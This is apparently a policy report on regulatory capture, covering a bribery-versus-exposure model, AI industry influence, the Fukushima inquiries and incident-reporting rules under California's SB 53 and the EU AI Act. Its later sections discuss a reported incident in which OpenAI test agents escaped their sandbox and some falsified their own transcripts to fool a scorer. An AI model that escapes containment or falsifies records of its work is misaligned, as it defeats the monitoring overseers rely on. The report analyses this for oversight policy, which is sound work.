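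A simpler version replaces the bonus with the risk of exposure. Suppose a company gains G if the regulator keeps quiet about a hazard. Each dollar of favour is worth k to the regulator, where k does the work of 1/(1+λ), so the company's best offer is worth kG. An outside investigator exposes the silence with probability p, which would cost the regulator L in reputation and earnings. The regulator's expected loss is pL, and silence stops paying when:

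pL > kG

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator's silence is worth $10 million to the company (G) and each dollar the company spends on favours is worth 10 cents to the regulator (k = 0.1). The regulator would lose $4 million if exposed (L), and the chance of exposure is 10% (p). The company's best offer is then worth $1 million to the regulator, whose expected loss from exposure is only $400,000. The company could tempt the regulator by spending just over $4 million on favours and still be almost $6 million better off. If the chance of exposure were above 25%, the company could not profitably offer enough to buy the regulator's silence.

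| Invented case | Best offer, kG | Expected loss, pL | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak investigator (p = 10%) | $1 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
| Strong investigator (p = 40%) | $1 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Weak investigator, but limits on later jobs (k = 0.03) | $0.3 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Strong investigator, but a larger prize (G = $100 million) | $10 million | $1.6 million | Yes |

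In the last case, the regulator would lose only $4 million even if exposure were certain. That is less than the offer is worth, so no investigator could deter the bargain through exposure alone. This is the troubling case for AI because a developer that avoids a long delay to an important model might gain far more than $100 million, while an official's career is worth the same whatever the size of the company.

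In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress responds to this kind of problem by accepting a less efficient contract under which the company gains less from the agency's silence. For AI, the law could require developers to report incidents to two agencies, so that a developer would gain little by buying the silence of one.

The original model has no outside investigator. The closest equivalent is in a companion paper with almost the same title, where Laffont and Tirole let advocacy groups act as "watchdogs" that can challenge a regulator's proposal at a hearing. Adding an investigator means assuming that nobody captures the investigator and that p is fixed. In practice, a company that controls the logs can lower p by deleting them.

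The formula also leaves out conscience, although many officials would report a hazard even if nobody could catch them hiding it. And it doesn't account for what happens after the first lapse. A heavy penalty discourages a regulator from keeping quiet, but it gives a regulator who has already kept quiet a stronger reason to hide the evidence.

### Capture without a bargain

A company can capture a regulator without a bribe or a promise on either side. Agrell and Gautier describe how this can happen when a government asks a regulator for a study of a company. A careful study would be expensive, and the company offers the regulator its own, less accurate study for free. The government can see that a study exists but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the regulator the same either way. The regulator saves the cost of doing its own study, and the company keeps more of its profit.

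They think this happened in Sweden, where the energy regulator oversaw 180 electricity distributors and the government had told it to regulate the quality of their service. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme, written by the distributors' association, that compensated customers for power cuts. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's proposal borrowed its structure and compensation amounts from the industry's scheme. That scheme may have been good, but the regulator could not have known this if it had not done its own analysis.

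An investigator who looks for concealed favours will find none in such a case. Exposure also does the regulator little harm, since consulting the people who know most about a subject is easy to defend. In the formula, L is close to zero, so raising p achieves almost nothing. The same is true of an official who sincerely shares the company's outlook. To detect either kind of capture, investigators would have to ask how the regulator formed its beliefs and whether anyone without a stake had checked them.

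### The evidence for AI

The United States still has no federal agency with general power over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The industry has therefore mostly influenced lawmakers and the few people who test models.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to map that influence through interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Of these, 15 described companies influencing which issues reached the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, 9 the management of information, and 7 cultural capture through status. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. The interviews are a useful record of what informed people suspected in 2024, but they cannot show that a company caused a particular decision.

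Political spending since then is easier to document. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed what it considered excessive regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The concentrated stakes fit Stigler's theory, but the theory is simplest when an industry wants one thing, and these companies were paying for opposite results. Neither donation is by itself evidence that a policy changed.

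People have also moved in both directions between AI companies and the US government's AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test models. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of a favour. A government that wants staff who understand the most advanced models has few places to recruit them other than AI companies, so this route to capture would be hard to close.

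The evidence is better for capture through dependence on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these arrangements first-hand but also have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their description nonetheless fits the Hugging Face inquiry, where concern about future access affected some of the investigators' judgment calls.

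METR regulates nobody, so this is not strictly regulatory capture. But any new agency that relied on such groups for its technical knowledge would have the same dependence, because it would receive assessments whose scope the developers had helped to choose, much as OSHA received the industry's estimates.

None of this evidence meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. It shows the influences that can lead to capture much more clearly than capture itself. The main reason to worry about capture in AI regulation is that developers hold most of the relevant information and employ many of the people who can interpret it, so a regulator could end up repeating their views even without being lobbied.

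### The charge that safety rules protect large companies

Some opponents of AI regulation say that safety rules are themselves a form of regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming start-ups.

Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new rivals, and he noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed a new major carrier since it was created in 1938. A rule can keep out competitors even if nobody intended it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of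 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Similarly, losing one engineer to paperwork would hurt an AI start-up with ten engineers more than a company with thousands.

This is a sound objection to badly designed rules, but it does not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss a case in which large textile companies stopped asking the government to change a limit on cotton dust once they had met it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but they may also have stopped because laws are hard to change or because the public liked this one. Every regulation leaves some companies better off than others, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so the fact that some companies benefit from a rule does not show capture.

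An industry can also be accused of capture for getting rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and say it has caused most of the alarm in recent decades. One method is pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides stricter state ones, as happened with late fees. An AI company that asks for a single national law may sincerely want to avoid dealing with fifty different ones, but it may also expect the national law to be weaker. Only a comparison with the laws it would replace can show whether it is weaker, because the company could support "regulation" in either case.

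How much a rule burdens small companies depends on how legislators write it, and they can exempt small companies or reduce their duties. Small companies can have political influence too. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

The charge that regulation favours large developers is stronger against a licence that companies need before they can train or release a model than against investigations after an accident. An investigation board does not decide who may enter the market, and a start-up with no serious incidents would mainly bear the cost of keeping records. Large developers could still gain an advantage if they supplied most of the board's experts, who might judge a small rival's failure more harshly than a similar failure at their old company.

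## What the Fukushima inquiries found about regulators and deference

Accusations of capture are hard to prove because most of the evidence is in the regulator's and the company's files. After the Fukushima accident, NAIIC was able to obtain those files, and it concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. Its chairman also blamed deference, where known risks go unchallenged because people are reluctant to question authority, colleagues or established practice. Other inquiries and later admissions by TEPCO largely support the finding of capture. The claim about deference is harder to test, and it started a dispute about whether a national culture can cause an accident.

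### How the reactors failed

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat long after it shuts down, and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi depended heavily on electricity. NAIIC's English summary, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), describes the sequence of events. At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the wiring. Reactors 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, and reactor 3 lost its remaining battery power before dawn on 13 March.

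According to TEPCO's analysis, fuel damage in reactor 1 had begun by about 18:50 on the first evening. Reactors 2 and 3 followed over the next three days, explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. TEPCO's manual for severe accidents assumed that staff could still read their instruments, but the loss of power, which engineers call a station blackout, made that impossible.

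### How NAIIC worked

The law gave NAIIC's ten members about six months. They and their staff spent more than 900 hours interviewing 1,167 people, visited nuclear plants nine times and sent three teams abroad. They also mailed a survey to 21,000 of the 55,000 households in the evacuation zones, and about half replied.

The commission met 19 times, and anyone could watch all but the first meeting online, in Japanese or English. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 38 key people testified at these meetings, including former prime minister Kan Naoto and former TEPCO president Shimizu Masataka. The Cabinet's committee held its hearings in private. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that the committee's chairman, Hatamura Yōtarō, an expert on how things fail, said openness would conflict with the aim of uncovering new facts.

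NAIIC took testimony both in public and in private. Its 38 public witnesses were about 3% of the people it interviewed, and it heard some key witnesses in private. Public testimony makes it harder for a minister to give different accounts to different audiences, but a junior official with a career to protect will probably say more in private.

NAIIC's terms of reference mattered as much as its methods. The Diet told it to investigate the history of decisions and approvals in nuclear policy as well as the accident itself. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood ruled out the equivalent questions about the company's decisions. NAIIC did not address some subjects, including whether Japan should keep nuclear power.

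### The evidence of capture

Japan's two main nuclear regulators both began inside organisations that promoted nuclear power. NISA, which enforced the rules, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which wrote the safety guidelines, began in a science agency that the government founded in the 1950s partly to develop the industry. These origins gave both regulators a motive for leniency, but they do not prove that either was lenient. NAIIC examined particular decisions to find out whether they were.

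NISA told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power (a station blackout) because it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. It then asked the companies to write a report justifying that conclusion. NISA failed to answer several requests for evidence of this, and NAIIC obtained it only by using its legal right to demand information.

The oldest reactors were designed to withstand earthquakes with a peak acceleration of 265 gal, about 27% of gravitational acceleration. In 2006 the NSC issued stricter earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them. TEPCO's interim reports used a figure of 600 gal but covered only the reactor buildings and a few important installations. NISA accepted the first report despite its limited coverage.

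The final reports were due in June 2009. TEPCO had learned by then that it would have to reinforce many parts of the plant, and it postponed the deadline to January 2016 without asking anyone. NISA knew and did not object. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on reactors 1 to 3.

From 2006, both TEPCO and the regulators knew that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all power. TEPCO's engineers simulated a larger wave than the plant's designers had assumed, but senior managers dismissed the result as "academic", according to the private commission. The company estimated that sea barriers and other reinforcements would cost 80 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to a newspaper summary quoted in *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima* (Katz, 2012). NISA judged the height of possible waves by a method that power companies had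 improperly helped to develop, without checking whether it was valid.

NISA also kept no records of its tsunami evaluations and published nothing about them. Officials who let a company delay have little reason to fear exposure if outsiders cannot find out what the officials knew.

**Severe accidents.** In 1991 an NSC panel let operators decide how to prepare for accidents worse than their plants were designed to withstand. Some of the emergency equipment they installed was weaker than the equipment for normal operation, so the same shock could destroy both. When the regulators began to favour binding rules in 2010, the operators lobbied hard to slow the change through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

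NAIIC attributed the lobbying to fears that new rules might force the companies to halt existing reactors for modifications and might weaken their position in lawsuits, which opponents of nuclear power often brought. Suzuki's *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* reports that the private commission found these cases had turned safety into a question of legal compliance, decided by judges who were not nuclear experts. In such a case, a company that has met every rule has a good defence, but a stricter rule suggests that the old one was not good enough.

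The regulators had a similar problem because they had assured the public that nuclear power was safe. When the NSC began to revise its emergency guidelines in 2006, it worried that people living near the plants would ask why they now needed more protection.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA did not pass the relevant measures on to TEPCO. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on them. TEPCO's own inquiry made a similar complaint, though TEPCO had an interest in blaming the regulator. NISA's failure is poor evidence of capture, because nobody has shown that the industry wanted it to withhold the measures. NAIIC attributed the failure to a dislike of importing ideas from overseas.

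NAIIC described the result as a reversal of roles in which the regulators had become "prisoners" of the companies. The lobbying over severe accidents comes closest to meeting the three conditions that Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture. Practice abroad gives some measure of the public interest, the companies acted deliberately, and Japan still had no binding rules when the accident happened. The earthquake case is nearly as strong, since the government's own guidelines set the standard that TEPCO failed to meet. However, the regulators had been slow for decades, and it is uncertain how quickly they would have acted without pressure from the companies.

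### Too little knowledge to disagree

NAIIC blamed collusion, but it also wrote that a "lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'". The private commission explained that the power companies had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies. The civil service preferred generalists and, as Suzuki notes, moved people to a new post every two or three years, so an official who had just learned enough to question a tsunami model would soon be reassigned.

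According to the newspaper summary quoted by Katz, NISA officials did nothing about the reinforcements because they thought TEPCO was better placed to judge which work mattered and when to do it. An official might sincerely believe this, and it might even have been true. The case resembles that of the Swedish energy regulator that adopted the distributors' compensation scheme.

The same weakness showed during the emergency. When Kan asked whether pumping seawater into reactor 1 could restart the nuclear reaction, neither NISA's deputy head nor the NSC's chairman could give a proper answer, according to the Cabinet's committee. The prime minister's office began to manage the accident itself, partly because it distrusted their advice. NAIIC thought this made matters worse.

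Moving a nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promotes the industry removes a conflict of interest, but it does not teach the staff more about reactors. Strict limits on hiring from the industry could even leave the regulator with less expertise.

### What the other inquiries concluded

| Inquiry | Appointed by | Could it compel evidence? | People interviewed | Why the plant was unprepared | Did the earthquake damage reactor 1? |
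|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIIC | The Diet | Yes, through the Diet's investigative powers | 1,167 | Collusion and capture | Possibly |
| Cabinet's committee | The prime minister | No | Almost 800 | Poor preparation and a "myth of safety" | Most likely not |
| Private commission | A new foundation | No | More than 300 | The safety myth, and weak regulators with overlapping duties | Unlikely |
| TEPCO | The company | Only from its own staff | About 600 | Nobody could have foreseen so large a tsunami | No |

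The Cabinet's committee (ICANPS) criticized TEPCO more harshly than it criticized officials. It reported that NISA had been convinced that an accident serious enough to damage a reactor's containment vessel would not happen in Japan, but it did not explain how NISA had come to believe this. It also did not mention the close ties between the agencies and the companies. The committee had discussed setting up a team to examine legal regulation, but decided that its three existing teams were raising enough of the relevant issues.

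The LDP had feared that the committee would blame its earlier governments, but the committee did not. It did recommend a regulator independent of the promotion of nuclear power, so its members evidently knew that the existing regulator lacked this independence, although they had not described the problem.

The private commission agreed with NAIIC that the disaster was man-made, and mostly added historical background. Since the 1950s, governments had presented nuclear power as a "dream energy", and officials and companies had dismissed accidents abroad as irrelevant to Japan's superior technology. They avoided evacuation drills, which might have frightened the towns they needed to host reactors. To protect its independence, the foundation behind the commission refused donations from parties directly connected with the accident. It also chose not to work with a university, because the power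 industry funded many of them.

The agreement between these two inquiries is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Kurokawa Kiyoshi led the private commission at first, then left to chair NAIIC, and may have brought some ideas with him.

TEPCO pointed out in its report that its safety measures had passed every government inspection, which is a poor defence if the company had captured the inspectors. In October 2012 a reform task force led by TEPCO's president admitted that the company could have prevented the disaster, and that it had known improvements were necessary but feared the political, economic and legal consequences of making them. In December a task force member also accepted what NAIIC had said about collusive ties with the regulators.

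These admissions are some of the best evidence that NAIIC was right, because companies rarely admit negligence while people are claiming compensation. But TEPCO also hoped to restart its reactors at Kashiwazaki and needed to win back public trust, so it stood to gain from admitting fault.

### The dispute over reactor 1

All the inquiries accepted that the earthquake had cut off the outside power, but they disagreed about whether it had also broken something inside reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived. If the tsunami did all the damage, higher walls and waterproof generators would protect other plants, but if shaking can crack a reactor's pipes, plants that no tsunami could reach are also in danger. The answer also affects how much TEPCO is to blame, because it described the tsunami as unforeseeable and could hardly say that about an earthquake in Japan.

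NAIIC had several reasons for suspecting earthquake damage:

- Strong shaking began 30 seconds after the automatic shutdown and lasted more than 50 seconds, in a reactor that TEPCO had not reinforced.
- Contractors working on the fourth floor saw water leaking. That floor held the tanks and pipes of an emergency cooling system.
- Operators turned that cooling system off by hand at about 15:03. TEPCO said that it had been cooling the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. Several of the workers involved told NAIIC that they had been checking for a leak, because the pressure was falling rapidly.
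- TEPCO had taken its tsunami times from a wave gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore. The water therefore reached the plant later than the company's report stated, and one of reactor 1's emergency power supplies may have failed before the flood.
- Nobody heard or recorded the opening of a valve that should have relieved the pressure in the reactor. A small leak might have kept the pressure low enough for the valve to stay shut.

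The Cabinet's committee answered that the emergency generators of all six reactors had started normally after the earthquake and stopped only when the water came in. Reactor 1's pressure and water level also ruled out a large leak. Experts at a government nuclear safety body had found that a small leak might not show in the readings. According to NAIIC, such a leak could drain tens of tonnes of coolant in ten hours and damage the fuel. But TEPCO's analysis found that the fuel was already being damaged about four hours after the earthquake, so a leak that slow would more likely have added to the damage than caused it.

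NAIIC's summary describes earthquake damage as a possibility in one passage but concludes in another that the earthquake contributed to the damage. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later wrote only of a possibility, based on "indirect evidence". NAIIC was right that TEPCO could not rule out earthquake damage, but the evidence showed only that it was possible, because nobody, including NAIIC, had inspected the equipment.

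The dispute also shows the value and limits of powers to compel evidence. In interviews, NAIIC uncovered an explanation for the cooling system's shutdown that contradicted the company's, but radiation kept inspectors out regardless of their legal powers.

### The claim that the disaster was "Made in Japan"

In his preface to the English summary, Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, and insularity. He thought the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had been in charge.

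The Japanese version contained no such claim. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?*, Ikeda translated the corresponding passage, in which Kurokawa traced capture to Japan's years of rapid growth, when politicians, officials and businesses united behind national goals. He mentioned nearly 50 years of government by one party, the hiring of graduates in yearly batches, promotion by seniority and jobs for life. He added that the Japanese had come to regard all this as normal, but the passage is mainly about institutions.

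The Japanese version is the official one and prevails wherever the English differs, according to NAIIC's download page as reproduced by Mediaterre. On an academic mailing list, Michio Nitta (2012) reported hearing that Kurokawa had held the cultural explanation as an opinion before the investigation. This account is second-hand, but it would explain why the preface fits so badly with the summary's main conclusions, which name organisational and regulatory systems as the root causes.

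The critics did not deny that capture had occurred. Ikeda, who heads a Japanese policy institute, accepted that TEPCO had been grossly negligent and that the government had been captured. But he pointed out that economists had developed the idea of capture outside Japan and that American power companies lobbied even more intensely than Japanese ones. He argued that if the cause were peculiar to the Japanese, other countries could consider their own reactors safe.

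Ikeda disputed one part of the finding, NAIIC's statement that the power companies had tried to steer radiation research towards finding fewer health hazards. He replied that he knew of no researcher who had presented flawed science because of such steering. This does not refute NAIIC, which claimed only, in the passage he translated, that the companies had tried, but it is a fair warning against assuming that an attempt at influence succeeded.

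*Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture* (Curtis, 2012) called the cultural explanation "the ultimate cop-out". Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that if culture explains what people do, nobody has to take responsibility for it. People made their own choices, and some did not defer to authority. TEPCO's head office ordered the plant's manager, Yoshida Masao, to stop pumping seawater into reactor 1, but he carried on. NAIIC's members, who were also Japanese, wrote a report that harshly criticised the authorities. Curtis did not think the habit of putting the organisation before the public was uniquely Japanese, because he saw it in the American banks that failed in 2008 too.

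Katz objected in a second post that if no Japanese person could have done better, Japan would have to close all its nuclear plants. Katz also cited the Onagawa plant, further up the coast, which survived the tsunami because a former vice-president of its operator had insisted on a higher sea wall. But NAIIC found a lack of proper preparation at Onagawa too, and called the plant's escape a lucky coincidence. Both may be right, since a good wall can protect a plant whose other defences are poor.

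The cultural explanation had some defenders. Gregory Kasza (2012), who agreed with much of the criticism, replied on the mailing list that individuals who defy a stereotype do not refute a claim about culture. He was right about the logic: most people in an organisation can be deferential even if Yoshida was not. Nor does explaining why people deferred excuse them for it. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later wrote that NAIIC had never meant to let individuals off the hook. Their responsibility needed a separate inquiry, and NAIIC had concentrated on institutions because new people in the same positions could easily repeat the mistakes. (A citizens' panel later forced the trial of three former TEPCO executives, after prosecutors had declined to indict them.)

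More seriously, obedience to authority does not fit the evidence of capture. NISA had legal authority over TEPCO. An obedient company would have finished its earthquake checks in 2009, but TEPCO gave itself more than six extra years, and NISA yielded.

During the emergency, TEPCO deferred to the government. Its head office wanted to stop the seawater injection because Prime Minister Kan had not approved it. NAIIC also criticised the company for guessing at the government's wishes instead of stating plainly how many workers it wanted to withdraw from the plant. Kan believed TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. NAIIC concluded that he had misunderstood, but the Cabinet's committee and the private commission could not determine whether he had.

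People in both cases deferred to whoever seemed able to hurt or help them at the time. This happens in other countries too. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, accused the US nuclear regulator of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. Kwak's examples of cultural capture all came from American finance.

### The practices behind the culture

In 2018 Kurokawa made a more specific argument with Ninomiya, that groupthink and collusion can form in many places but Japanese employment practices had made them more likely. An employee who expects to spend a whole career in one organisation, and to rise by seniority, has a lot to lose by contradicting a superior. An engineer who quits in protest may struggle to find another job, because Japanese companies rarely hire people mid-career.

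Kurokawa and Ninomiya propose an "obligation to dissent", requiring people to voice disagreement whatever their age or rank. They also suggest bringing in senior staff from outside. They offer thin support for these ideas, mainly a management book by a former head of General Electric and a McKinsey study of how companies adopt digital technology, neither of which tested whether dissent prevents accidents. An obligation to dissent also does little for an employee whose boss still decides on promotions.

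Japanese officials had earlier rejected a proposal that would have changed those incentives. Gregory Clark, a former member of a nuclear safety committee, recalled in the Financial Times in 2012 that he had suggested encouraging whistleblowers, sometimes with money. The acting chairman told him that it was "quite contrary to Japanese culture to encourage disloyalty to the organisation". The chairman was using culture as an excuse to keep a policy that helped preserve that culture.

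The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned* (2014), an American review, found that the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture was an important contributing factor in the accident. "Culture" here means how an organisation treats safety, which managers can change. The cultural claim about Fukushima can be tested once it refers to things that people did or failed to do.

| Practice | Its effect in Japan | What an investigator could check elsewhere |
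|---|---|---|
| Careers spent in one organisation | Dissent was expensive | How many senior staff came from outside, and what happened to the last person who objected |
| A new post every two or three years | Officials relied on the companies' judgement | Whether the regulator's staff can redo a company's calculations |
| Companies writing the regulator's reasons | NISA had a justification for ignoring blackouts | Who wrote the first draft of a decision |
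| Missing records and unpublished evaluations | Outsiders could not tell what NISA knew about tsunamis | Whether minutes exist, and who can read them |
| Promises that the technology is safe | New precautions looked like admissions | Whether anyone delayed a precaution to avoid alarming the public |
| No reward for whistleblowers | Staff had little reason to report problems | How many warnings came from staff, and what managers did about them |

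An investigator could ask the same questions about an AI company. For example, nobody outside OpenAI yet knows whether anyone there disagreed with the advice in June to let the hacking test continue, or what consequences they would have faced for saying so.

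## Which incidents must be reported and which investigated

Investigators can question a company about an incident only after two decisions. The company first decides whether the event is serious enough to report to the authorities, a step called notification, and an official then decides whether to investigate it. If the company wrongly decides not to report the event, or the official wrongly decides not to investigate it, the investigators cannot use their legal powers.

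### Thirty years to write a reporting rule

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress also ordered the CSB to make companies report the accidents within its remit, meaning those that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The board opened in 1998 without a reporting rule, and for two decades it learned of accidents mainly from the news and from the National Response Center, a federal hotline for spills. Air Alliance Houston and other environmental groups sued the board in December 2017, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave it twelve months to issue one.

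The rule, which took effect in March 2020, gives a company eight hours to report a release that kills someone, sends someone to hospital as an inpatient, or does at least $1 million of damage. The report covers basic facts such as the time, the chemical and the number of casualties. A plant manager can find these out without knowing why the accident happened or who was at fault, so the company has little room to interpret them in its own favour.

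The board then chooses which incidents to investigate. Companies have filed several hundred reports since 2020, but over its history the CSB has sent teams to only six or seven incidents a year. The Act requires it to investigate any accident that kills or seriously injures a member of the public, or that could have killed or injured a number of them, including some near misses. But Congress never funded enough staff to investigate everything the Act covers, so in practice the board has had to choose even among these cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the board in 2008 for leaving accidents uninvestigated.

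The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, though it gives most of them only a short inquiry. It can choose which road crashes to investigate. The United States has more than a thousand aircraft accidents a year, which are expensive but feasible to investigate. It has millions of road crashes, far too many for the NTSB to investigate them all.

### How nuclear regulators rate severity

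The chemical rule sets a threshold but does not grade accidents by severity. Nuclear regulators grade events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 (a deviation with no safety significance) to 7 (a major accident). Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated at level 7.

An event can score on this scale even if nobody received any radiation, because raters also consider how many layers of protection were left. A near accident at a power plant with no safety provisions remaining is a level 3. Countries that use the scale are supposed to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency within 24 hours about any event rated level 2 or above.

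The scale exists to inform the public, and no rating on it requires an investigation. Using it to trigger an inquiry into the regulator would also have worked badly at Fukushima, because the regulator, NISA, set the rating and would therefore have decided when the inquiry could start. NISA provisionally rated the accident 4 on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7 only on 12 April, though much of the delay may have been due to honest uncertainty.

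AI has no agreed scale of this kind. Three US agencies listed incident severity scores among the areas for future work in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks.)

### What AI developers must report

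| Law or bill | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", of four kinds | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
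| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | In force |
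| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Evasion of human control, theft of models, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | US Secretary of Commerce | Introduced 25 June 2026, not law |

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other harms.

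According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a much higher threshold for safety incidents, tying them to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition, which simplifies compliance but means that any gap in California's wording now exists in three states. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that, by the end of November, no AI agent's escape from its test environment had clearly met that definition.

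### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, as Mission Local recounts. His reasoning is easy to reconstruct for most of the statute's definition. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

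| An incident counts if... | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| a catastrophic risk causes harm (the law has in mind more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event) | Far less damage |
| the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no injuries |
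| a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguable |

The deception category requires no injury, and its exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Some of the agents also falsified their own transcripts, which nobody had asked them to do. Press accounts have made the category look narrower than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, omits the category and reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

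OpenAI would still have had a good defence. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that did not exist, and a scorer for a test may not count as "monitoring". The falsifications investigators found were small trials, which hardly demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. Snow was probably right about the law. But he spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified transcripts, so the state announced its answer before the public knew the most relevant facts. When Mission Local asked later, the emergency office replied that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it does not address the deception category.

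Under the chemical rule, whether a worker spent the night in hospital is a question of fact, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a judgement that the developer makes first. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When a company files no reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no reportable incidents or failed to report them.

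Before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and KQED reports that they softened the bill to overcome pushback from the industry. Companies can influence such a rule years before any official has to apply it. The change is far from proof of capture, since a legislator could reasonably have wanted to spare companies from reporting harmless events.

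Even a qualifying report would not have led to a safety investigation. Under SB 53, the emergency office collects and reviews reports and summarises them for the Legislature and the Governor, but it does not have to find out why an incident happened.

### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, although it is uncertain whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm that has occurred, and the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidance is not binding. The code's five-day deadline for such breaches also implies that they count as serious incidents.

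Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that there was a duty. For a company in OpenAI's position, filing an unnecessary report was less risky than failing to file a required one. The attack was already widely known, so a report revealed little, while failing to file a required one could lead to a fine.

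That reasoning applies less to incidents that attract less attention. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

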